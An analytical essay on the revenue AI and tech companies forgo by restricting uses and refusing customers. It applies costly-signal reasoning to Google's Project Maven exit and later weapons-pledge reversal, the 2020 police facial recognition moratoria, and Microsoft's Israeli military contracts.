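# Revenue AI developers give up by restricting uses and refusing customers

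## How a refused sale can reveal what a company values

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large artificial intelligence models, but they may forbid customers to use a model for weapons or mass surveillance, turn away companies that a rival state controls, or walk away from a military contract whose terms they dislike. Each of these decisions gives up revenue, and a company can point to the lost revenue as proof of principle. A skeptic can reply that the sum was small, or that the company earned it back through publicity. To judge between them, we need to estimate how much revenue the company lost and consider whether a company indifferent to the principle would also have refused.

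### Two ways of turning money away

A usage policy is the set of contract terms that list what customers may not do with a developer's models. Each prohibition, such as a ban on mass domestic surveillance, is a usage restriction, and the developer still serves the customer for other purposes. A police department, for example, may be allowed to draft press releases with a chatbot but not to identify faces with it. A refused customer is a buyer the developer will not serve at all, however harmless the intended use. For example, a firm may be unable to open an account because of who owns it.

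A single contract can restrict both uses and customers. In its terms for schools, Anthropic requires customers to follow its Usage Policy and its Supported Regions Policy, which lists the countries and regions it serves. The contract incorporates both policies by reference, so they bind the customer even though their full text isn't included.

Contract terms do not stop determined violators, so developers also check accounts. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), a Safeguards team monitors use and may warn, suspend or cut off people who break the rules. In the first half of 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. It had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months. These totals combine violations of every policy and include both consumer and business accounts, so outsiders cannot use them to calculate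 lost revenue.

Some customers buy AI models through a cloud reseller rather than directly from the developer. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. A restriction on these buyers works only if the reseller passes on the terms and somebody watches for breaches. A ban on companies with certain owners also requires somebody to check who owns each buyer.

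A restriction may cost a developer very little until the developer enforces it, because the developer can keep collecting money from customers who ignore it. Customers whom Anthropic identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. This amount doesn't measure what Anthropic's principles cost it, since some of the breaches may have had nothing to do with surveillance or weapons, and EconoTimes notes that the company did not predict losing all of that business.

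### From the headline figure to the net cost

Forgone revenue is what the developer would have earned from the sales it refused. The net cost of a refusal is that revenue, minus the expense of serving the customer and whatever the refusal gained in other customers, staff or goodwill, plus any losses from retaliation. The refused customer or its allies may retaliate by imposing losses beyond the sale itself, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during their 2026 dispute. News stories almost never report the net cost, and their figures can be wrong in several ways at once.

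Government contracts usually have a ceiling, the most an agency may spend under the agreement. The US Defense Department's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had a ceiling of $200 million, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*. The agency doesn't have to spend that much, so a company that gives up such an award loses only the orders it would have received, which may be worth a fraction of the ceiling.

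It is also easy to misjudge a company's size, because AI developers often report run-rate revenue, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), attributed Anthropic's formula to a person familiar with it. The company multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had reached $47 billion in May 2026 (Fortune, 2026), but its actual revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Both figures can be correct because sales were growing very fast. If Anthropic refused a customer worth 1% of its revenue, the loss would look like $470 million based on the run rate, but $163 million based on actual six-month revenue.

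The $16.3 billion comes from the S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Strauss and O'Reilly call the filing the first largely audited look at the finances of a leading AI company, which makes it much better evidence than a leaked run rate. However, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) point out in *Anthropic, First Read* that Anthropic books its cloud-marketplace sales gross, so its reported revenue includes the reseller's share. Because Anthropic does not disclose how much it pays each reseller, outsiders cannot tell how much of a refused marketplace sale the company would have kept.

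Refusing a customer also saves the cost of serving it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, the data-center capacity that runs its models. That is about 48 cents of compute per dollar of revenue. The research site Sacra cautions that this spending covers more than answering customers' requests, so the ratio does not establish a gross margin, and the compute cost of serving one more customer was probably lower than that. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, 10% for the half-year, would be a worse guide to the profit lost on a refused sale, because it also deducts research and salaries that the company would have paid for anyway.

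The cost of refusing a sale depends as much on spare capacity as on the average margin. Anthropic arranges most of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead and rents more expensive short-term capacity when demand exceeds supply. By Sacra's figures, $5 billion of this short-term capacity was the main reason margins fell in the third quarter of 2026. In a quarter like that, turning a customer away frees capacity for another buyer or lets the company rent less, so the refusal may cost almost nothing. In a slump, a company that must still pay for idle chips loses nearly a dollar of profit for every dollar of sales it refuses. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure agreements in the S-1, 70% of it non-cancellable.

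The revenue a refused sale would have brought in is the hardest number to find, because forgone sales never appear in anyone's accounts. The buyer might have chosen a competitor, ordered little, or come back for ten times as much after a successful trial. The developer's loss can also be much smaller than the contract's headline value. Suppose a developer refuses an agency contract with a $200 million ceiling, under which the agency would have ordered $120 million. A reseller would have kept $20 million of that, and serving the agency would have cost $40 million. The developer has given up $60 million, before counting any retaliation or any benefit from the refusal.

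### When a refusal is informative

The net cost matters because of signaling theory, which the economist Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain how a good job applicant could convince an employer who cannot observe ability directly. The theory now covers many kinds of promise. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a paper on environmental ratings, contrasts spending that a firm cannot recover, such as the cost of decommissioning a coal boiler, with a net-zero pledge, which any firm can publish regardless of its intentions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies the same idea to AI developers, arguing that a statement of ethical commitment cannot by itself signal ethical intent. It adds that an expensive signal may be incompatible with staying competitive.

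A costly signal is an action that reveals a commitment because a company without that commitment would not find it worth the price. Let c be the cost of refusing: the profit on the lost sale plus expected retaliation. Let B be the commercial or reputational gain from refusing, and let h be the value that a committed company places on not supplying the use. An uncommitted company refuses only when B is greater than c. A committed company also counts h, so it refuses when B + h is greater than c. The two behave differently only when

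B < c < B + h.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) makes the same kind of argument about software agents that advertise their own abilities. Agents stop benefiting from overclaiming once the burden it brings outweighs the gain, and that burden must stay light enough for honest agents to bear.

Suppose a company that refuses a sale gives up c = $200 million and gains publicity worth B = $50 million. An uncommitted company would lose $150 million by refusing, so it makes the sale. A committed company also values not making the sale at h = $250 million, so by its own values it comes out $100 million ahead and refuses. Anyone who sees the refusal can tell that the company is committed. If the publicity were worth B = $300 million instead, the uncommitted company would gain $100 million by refusing. Both kinds of company would then refuse, and an outsider couldn't tell from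 the refusal which kind it was.

If there is also a 10% chance that the refused customer retaliates and inflicts 3,000 in damage, the expected loss of 300 raises c to 500. The uncommitted company would now lose 200 by refusing, so it sells. The committed company still refuses, because refusing leaves it 50 better off, and the refusal is informative again. If the chance of retaliation were 20%, c would be 800 and both companies would sell. A sale would then be poor evidence of indifference, because a company that cared a good deal would also have sold.

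Every figure in that calculation is what the company expected when it decided. Suppose it had put the chance of retaliation at 1%. Then c would have been only 230, less than the 300 it hoped to gain, and even an uncommitted company would have refused. If retaliation came anyway, the company would lose 3,000, but the loss would reveal only bad luck or bad judgment. A company that took the 10% risk and escaped retaliation would finish 100 ahead in cash, and its refusal would still be informative. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the risk the company saw from what it knew at the time, rather than add up the eventual losses, as commentators naturally do.

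A threat can lead a company to reconsider its refusal. If the customer now openly threatens to retaliate and the company raises its estimate of the chance of retaliation to 50%, the cost of continuing to refuse rises to 1,700. With B still at 300, only a company with h above 1,400 would keep refusing. Giving in at this point would not show that the first refusal was insincere, because the first decision implied an h above 200 and the second implies only that h is below 1,400. In general, a refusal implies that h is greater than c minus B, the net cost the company expected, and a later reversal can set an upper limit.

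In practice, B is the weak point of this inference because much of it lies inside the company. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that morale could fall and employees could leave if they came to feel that the company was not living up to its values, since many had joined for its safety mission. An owner who cared only about profit might therefore refuse a contract to keep engineers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. That duty allows a positive h but does not determine its size.

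The inequality also assumes that both kinds of company gain the same B. Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI, explain why this assumption can fail. An aggressive state gains more from looking restrained than a restrained state does, because it plans to exploit the trust later, so it will make any up-front sacrifice that a restrained state would make. Similarly, an insincere developer could refuse one small contract to win a reputation it can profit from. If it expects to gain 350 from that reputation, while a sincere company has B = 50 and h = 250, no cost can separate them, because any cost high enough to deter the insincere company would also deter the sincere one.

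### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts costly signals about AI into four kinds, which differ in when, and whether, the sender bears the cost. Tying hands means making a public commitment that will embarrass or otherwise hurt the sender if it backs down, such as a pledge to test models before release. The sender incurs sunk costs at the start, such as the money spent building a test facility. Installment costs come later, as with a promise to keep verifying AI systems for years. The sender pays reducible costs up front but can offset them over time, depending on what it does next; CSET's examples include investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

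The political scientist Kai Quek derived the scheme by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), he tested whether people find the four kinds of signal believable. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly, and then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

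| Kind of cost | What respondents read about X | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Has paid, and cannot recover the cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Pays only if it does not carry out the threat | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Will pay over time, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Has paid, and recovers the cost if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

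For the first three kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than none; the slight drops in the table are not statistically significant. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. High costs raised belief, but the evidence is weakest for installments, where the difference between a high cost and no cost was not significant (p = 0.147). Quek writes in the abstract of the journal version, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), that each mechanism can improve credibility when the costs are high. For installments, that claim rests on the comparison between high and low costs, which is only just significant (p = 0.040). Reducible costs raised belief at both the low and high levels.

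The rows are only roughly comparable. A cost of zero should mean the same thing in all four experiments, but scores at that level range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone moved answers by more than a point. The experiments also measured what ordinary people believe about imaginary countries that threaten war. They did not measure whether the sender is sincere, or how an investor or a defense official would read a company's promise to hold back. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

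With those limits, the scheme fits refusals fairly well. A one-off refused contract is mostly a sunk cost, because the company loses the deal when it says no and can't get it back by dropping the principle later. A standing ban on a class of customers is an installment cost, because the company loses sales every quarter and loses more as the market grows. *Decoding Intentions* applies the same reasoning to Anthropic's early decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product.

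Quek points out that the sender of a signal paid for in installments may stop paying, and a developer can lift a ban whenever it likes. On the day of the announcement, outsiders have little more than a promise, so Quek suggests that the sender also tie its hands, for example by making the ban so public that lifting it would be embarrassing. After three years of lost sales, outsiders have much better evidence, but only about those three years. Even a signal that was sincere when the company sent it can be a poor forecast, because leaders change and so do the aims of leaders who stay. Patell and Guest call this problem a type shift.

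Reducible costs raise a different problem for anyone trying to infer a company's values. A developer might spend heavily on courting privacy-minded customers and recover the money only if it keeps its ban on surveillance. Respondents in Quek's experiment would probably have found that promise convincing, and they would have had good reason to expect the company to keep it. But the recovered money belongs in B. The more money a refusal brings in, the longer the company is likely to keep refusing, and the less an outsider can conclude about whether it would refuse at a loss.

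## Google leaves Project Maven in 2018 and drops its weapons pledge in 2025

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a US military program for analyzing drone video, was the first refusal by a large AI developer to attract wide attention. Google has since reversed most of the policy behind that refusal. Leaked emails give some idea of what the work might have been worth, and outsiders can compare the commitment with Google's decisions over the next eight years.

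### The drone contract

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software found and labeled buildings and other objects in drone footage, which helped Air Force analysts pick out targets, according to The Intercept (2019). Google joined late in 2017. Its engineers first worked on detection, classification and limited tracking of certain kinds of object, according to an internal timeline obtained by The Intercept for *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). They were also refining the user interface, and a team visited Beale Air Force Base in California to meet the analysts who would use it. Google was therefore tailoring a product to one military customer rather than selling the same software to everybody.

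Google did its Project Maven work through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, on terms that barred press releases without mutual consent. Aileen Black of the defense sales team warned colleagues that the news would get out anyway. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, worried about what would happen if the media decided that Google was secretly building AI weapons.

Google's work on Project Maven became public in March 2018. About a dozen employees resigned, and thousands signed a petition against the contract. The number of signatures was about 3,000 according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, and about 4,000 according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. At the start of June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it let the contract run out rather than end it early.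 In March 2019 Kent Walker, then Google's head of global affairs, told staff that another contractor, which he didn't name, would take over and would keep using Google's cloud servers for some of the work.

Accounts of the contract's value differ. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told employees that it was "only" for $9 million. Black's email of September 2017 valued the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, including $15 million for Google over 18 months. Google's share came to $10 million a year, so Greene's figure is about right for one year but too low for the full term. Black added a sales team's forecast for its new customer, writing that as the program grew, spending "is budgeted at 250 M per year". The Intercept took this to be Google's expected revenue. It could also be the Pentagon's budget for everyone working on Maven, since Black had just distinguished the total from Google's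 share. In that case, Google would have earned $125 million to $150 million a year if it had kept the same 50% to 60% share.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $110.9 billion in 2017, or $9 million about every 43 minutes and $250 million about every 20 hours. The larger sum mattered more to the cloud division, which had revenue of $4.1 billion that year. The sales team also saw Maven as a way into bigger contracts. Executives called the program "directly related" to a cloud contract worth billions, and Black described the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless". A fair estimate of the forgone revenue has to include some value for those prospects.

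### What the AI Principles prohibited

A week after the Maven announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. Google promised not to design or deploy AI for "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also excluded "technologies that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose went against international law and human rights.

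Google could still do much military work. It said it would continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work. The wording was also open to dispute. The "principal purpose" of a program that labels drone footage could be read as injuring people, or as recognizing objects for an analyst who then decides what to do. The surveillance clause depended on "internationally accepted norms", which Google didn't define. When judging likely uses, the company would also consider whether it was providing general-purpose tools or custom solutions, a distinction that became important in 2026. In December 2018 Google also said that it would not sell general-purpose facial recognition for the time being.

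In 2021, while Google's weapons pledge was in force, Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud services to Israeli public bodies for $1.2 billion under Project Nimbus. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred both companies from shutting off the service or denying it to particular government entities. A supplier that cannot turn away a government body has given up the main way of enforcing a usage restriction. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence, but *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) says the contract provides AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms makers.

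### The JEDI withdrawal

In October 2018, days before bids were due, Google left the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single cloud system for the US military worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Google gave both an ethical and a practical reason, although many people remember the withdrawal as a second refusal on principle. The company said it could not be sure the work would align with its AI Principles, and that parts of the contract were outside its current government certifications, according to its statement in The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race*.

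Google was unlikely to win JEDI because it lacked the necessary certification. The contract involved classified data, and Google had only provisional approval to handle government data of "moderate" sensitivity. Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, according to Firstpost. If Google put its chances at 5%, the expected revenue was at most $500 million over the decade, or $50 million a year, before the cost of bidding.

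Google also said it would have bid for parts of JEDI if the Pentagon had split the contract among several vendors (pbokelly, 2018, *Google Drops Out of Pentagon's $10 Billion Cloud Competition*). It may have had no objection to the customer and simply wanted the parts it could win. Or it may have wanted to avoid weapons work, which a sole supplier would have to host but one of several vendors could leave to a competitor.

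Later events favor the practical explanation for Google's withdrawal but don't settle the matter. The Pentagon gave JEDI to Microsoft in 2019, cancelled it in 2021 after a lawsuit by Amazon, and in December 2022 divided its replacement, with a ceiling of $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. By then Google had better certifications. It joined the new contract while the 2018 pledge was still in force, so the Principles did not stop it from running cloud services for the Pentagon once the other obstacles were gone. In the end Google lost no revenue by withdrawing from JEDI, because no company ever earned money from the contract.

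### Critics and successors

Critics in Washington contrasted Google's reluctance to help the Pentagon with its interest in China, where it was planning a censored search engine called Dragonfly. According to Data Center Dynamics, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, secretly visited the Pentagon at the end of September 2018 to smooth relations. The criticism continued in March 2019, when General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military. That July the investor Peter Thiel called for the FBI and CIA to investigate the company, and President Trump said his administration would take a look. Retaliation appears to have cost Google close to nothing, since the government did not blacklist it and the Pentagon later gave it a place on the cloud contract.

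The Maven work went to other companies. Palantir, a data-analysis firm, stepped in soon after Google left and has remained the main industry partner, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. In May 2024 it won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System, a digital map that commanders use to run operations. A year later the Pentagon added $795 million, as Maher (2025), in *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, reports. (The $13 billion that Tom's Hardware gives for the program is ten times Maher's total and may be a misplaced decimal point.)

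The combined ceiling is $1.275 billion over five years, or $255 million a year, almost exactly the figure in Black's email. The match is partly coincidence, since actual spending may fall below the ceiling and Palantir's platform does far more than label video. But the sales team was right that Maven could become a large business. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), the deputy defense secretary moved in March 2026 to make Palantir's system a program of record, a status meant to give it stable funding.

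After Google left, the Pentagon still had enough suppliers and software. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they generally saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer. Its contracting rules were the main deterrent.

### Removing the pledge

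On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports, based on an archived copy, that all four entries were still online on January 30.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, used a blog post, *Responsible AI*, to explain why the company dropped the pledge. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies now publish their own frameworks. They also argued that democracies should lead in the global competition over AI and that companies should help build AI that "supports national security". Only the argument about competition and national security bears directly on weapons. The frameworks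 they cite, such as the US government's guide to managing AI risk, are no substitute for a ban on building weapons. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention weapons or surveillance in the post.

Google replaced the list with promises to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. It had also promised to weigh benefits against risks in 2018, but in addition to the prohibitions. Outsiders can't check how a company weighs benefits and risks in private, whereas discovering a weapons contract would show them that it had broken a ban on weapons.

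Five months later Google received one of four Pentagon AI awards worth up to $200 million each. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, with Google's Gemini as the first model. More than 1.3 million personnel used the platform in its first five months, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements* from the War Department (the Defense Department's new name).

### The classified agreement of 2026

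On April 27, 2026, Google amended that contract to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The military may use them for "any lawful government purpose", a version of the "any lawful use" clause that Anthropic had refused two months earlier. The agreement includes language discouraging the use of Google's AI for mass surveillance within the United States or for autonomous weapons without adequate human supervision. But Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions, and it must help change its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

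These terms come from leaks. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces the central phrase to a single anonymous source at The Information, a technology news site, but people familiar with the terms gave the Financial Times much the same account for *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, and Google has confirmed the amendment. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on May 1, but in July US Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) was still asking it for the contract language.

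Lawyers who examined the reported wording doubted that it restrained the Pentagon much. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that OpenAI's agreement seemed to include some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's had no such guarantee. He added that the public had seen less of OpenAI's contract, so other clauses might undermine its guarantee.

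Google did withdraw from one military project that year, a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It dropped out on February 11, after its proposal had advanced. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records mention an ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Several employees who had worked on the entry were disappointed. A Google spokesperson later defended the classified agreement by saying that giving the Pentagon access to existing models does not amount to developing custom ones, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google had drawn the same distinction between general-purpose tools and custom solutions in 2018.

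Employees objected again on the day Google signed, when more than 600 of them, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). They argued that Google could be sure of avoiding such harms only by rejecting all classified work, because otherwise the military might use its models without employees knowing or being able to stop it. They also wanted a standing ethics board with employee members, according to Quartz (2026). The next day Walker told staff that Google had "proudly" worked with defense departments since its earliest days.

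The letter eventually drew about 1,000 signatures. Alphabet had about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017 and about 190,000 in 2025, so the share who signed fell from roughly 5% over Maven to about 0.5%. Opposition probably fell by less than that, since many employees did not know about the deal. A former engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organize.

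Some employees left, but their departures did not change the agreement. Alex Turner, a researcher who had fought the agreement from inside, recalls in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026) that senior managers insisted Google would not cave and that Hassabis later maintained that the AI Principles "haven't changed". A Google director had resigned over the military contracts in June, according to *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on routing power through electrical grids, left because of the company's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed unable to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI (the BBC's interviews are summarized in Chinese in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, 王, 2026). Google replied that it reviews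 public-sector contracts against its AI Principles and acceptable use policy.

### What the pledge cost and what it signaled

If Google had earned the full $250 million a year from Maven from 2019 through 2024, a generous assumption, it would have made $1.5 billion, about 0.1% of the $1.54 trillion in revenue that Alphabet reported for those six years. If the $250 million was the budget for the whole program, Google's share would have been closer to $800 million. Even that is probably too high, because Palantir's contract did not reach a comparable annual ceiling until 2025, the year Google dropped the pledge. Google would also have had to spend money to do the work, so its net loss would be smaller still. Google may have lost more by giving up its position, because every US combatant command now uses Palantir's software and a newcomer would struggle to displace it.

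Google also gained from leaving. In the survey of machine-learning researchers, the people an AI company most needs to hire, 59% supported the decision not to renew Maven and only 9% opposed it. If the dispute had driven away 500 engineers, and each had cost $500,000 to replace, Google would have lost $250 million, as much as the most optimistic forecast of a year's Maven revenue. In the earlier inequality, B may well have exceeded c. If so, a company with no objection to weapons work would also have left Maven, and the decision is weak evidence that Google had one. The leaked emails are consistent with this, because the executives in them worry about Google's image rather than about what the software might do. But they were discussing sales and publicity, so we shouldn't expect them to have raised ethical objections there.

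Publishing the Principles did little to bind Google, so it added little to the signal. Google attached no penalty to breaking them, appointed no outside monitor and promised no notice before changing them. When it deleted the list, it faced critical headlines and angry employees, but no major customer is known to have left. The pledge was evidence of what Google intended in 2018, when staff were in revolt and military AI was a small market, but weak evidence of what it would do once the market grew and staff lost influence. Pichai led Google throughout, so a change of chief executive cannot explain the reversal.

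The 2025 deletion is better evidence of Google's priorities than the 2026 agreement. By April 2026 Google had seen the Pentagon designate Anthropic a supply chain risk for refusing similar terms, and even a company with strong objections might have signed to avoid the same treatment. Google faced no such public threat in February 2025. The award it won that July was worth at most $200 million, about 0.05% of Alphabet's revenue for the year, although Google presumably hoped for much more defense business. Its leaders evidently valued the written ban less than the chance to compete for that business.

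Google may still have some objection to building weapons. It got no public credit for leaving the drone contest, and its stated reason, a lack of engineers, concealed any ethical motive, so it can't have been seeking publicity. It might have wanted to avoid another staff revolt, or it might really have lacked the engineers. If ethics did decide the matter, Google gave up only a chance at part of a $100 million prize, and it went on selling the Pentagon the general-purpose models that most of its other customers buy.

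## Refusing police and surveillance customers

Google's decision in December 2018 not to sell general-purpose facial recognition has outlasted its weapons pledge. The technology identifies people by comparing their faces with a database of photographs, and the public worried most about its sale to police. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft also restricted their sales of it in a single week of June 2020, during nationwide protests over the killing of George Floyd, a Black man, by a Minneapolis police officer.

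### The facial recognition decisions of June 2020

IBM moved first, on June 8, and its refusal was the broadest of the three because it stopped selling to everybody, not just the police. In a letter to Congress signed by its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called this the boldest step yet by a big technology firm. But IBM kept supporting its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, so it gave up new sales rather than existing income.

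Those new sales might have been hard to win. Consumer Reports noted that researchers had found an error rate of almost 35% for darker-skinned women in IBM's software, against less than 1% for lighter-skinned men. In that test, the software had to guess a person's gender from a photograph, which is easier than identifying them. IBM did not publish the product's revenue, but it had a well-known accuracy problem and no large share of the market, so it had little to lose by leaving.

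The words "general purpose" also allowed IBM to keep selling some facial recognition systems. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million (about $70 million) contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that matches faces and fingerprints for police and immigration officers. IBM said the work was consistent with its 2020 commitment because the system searches a database of stored photographs and cannot take in live video. Most people who read the 2020 headlines would probably not have expected this contract.

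Amazon followed on June 10 with a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image-analysis software, saying it hoped to give Congress time to pass rules. The ban was global, according to Sun Journal, but Amazon exempted groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims. In May 2021, with no federal law imminent, Amazon extended the ban "until further notice" and declined to say why, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Continues Moratorium on Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software* (2021). It has not announced an end to the ban. The ban covers comparing faces in criminal investigations, so police can still use Rekognition for other purposes. In 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed an FBI project that uses Rekognition to search images for items such as weapons.

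When Amazon extended the ban, Courthouse News still could not establish how widely police had used the software. The little evidence on price suggests the business was tiny. In 2019 the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, the best-known police user, paid about $7 a month for its searches. If all of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States had paid the same, Amazon would have earned $1.5 million a year, or about 0.003% of its cloud division's 2020 revenue. Big-city forces would have paid more, and Amazon may have hoped to sell them other cloud services, but even a hundred times that sum would have been only about 0.3% of the division's revenue.

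Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said on June 11, 2020, that the company had not been selling facial recognition to US police and had no plans to do so until there was a national law, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. Microsoft therefore gave up no current revenue, although emails that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) released later that month showed its staff pitching the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration in 2017 and 2018. The pledge did not cover foreign police. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on facial recognition, and Microsoft later wrote the ban on US police departments into the terms for its cloud software.

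A company that suspends sales until Congress acts gives up less revenue than one that ends them permanently, because it can resume selling later under rules that protect it from criticism. It can also try to influence those rules. Crockford, of the ACLU of Massachusetts, complained in 2021 that Microsoft was lobbying on facial recognition laws, often against the wishes of local civil rights groups, while nearly 20 municipalities had banned government use of the technology outright.

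Google had no police product to withdraw. In 2021 it still did not sell facial recognition commercially, according to The Verge Today's *Amazon law enforcement police facial recognition software ban*, although it had made an exception in 2019 for approved media companies identifying celebrities in their footage. Google's cloud software detects faces in pictures but does not identify them. Google is the only one of the four companies that acted before the 2020 protests, and it stayed out of a market that Amazon was then trying to enter. But it decided this a few months after the Maven revolt, when another surveillance controversy would have been especially unwelcome.

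The June 2020 refusals are poor evidence of commitment. Amazon had defended police sales against civil liberties groups for two years, and gave way when the protests made the sales embarrassing. In the earlier inequality, c was close to zero and B was at its peak, so a company that cared nothing about wrongful arrests would have made the same announcement. Amazon's extension in 2021 is slightly better evidence, since the protests had died down by then, but avoiding a day of bad headlines was probably still worth more to Amazon than its police customers were. Police also still had suppliers, because specialist firms such as Clearview AI kept selling to them.

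### Microsoft cuts off part of Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft had to decide what to do about a paying surveillance customer, the Israeli military. The military had used Microsoft's technology for decades and came to depend on it much more during the war in Gaza. In March 2024 its use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times its level in the week before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, according to *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation. An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate phone calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance.

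The AP published those findings in February. In May, Microsoft (2025) replied that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence to date that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. This assurance was weak because Microsoft also conceded that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025, *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*).

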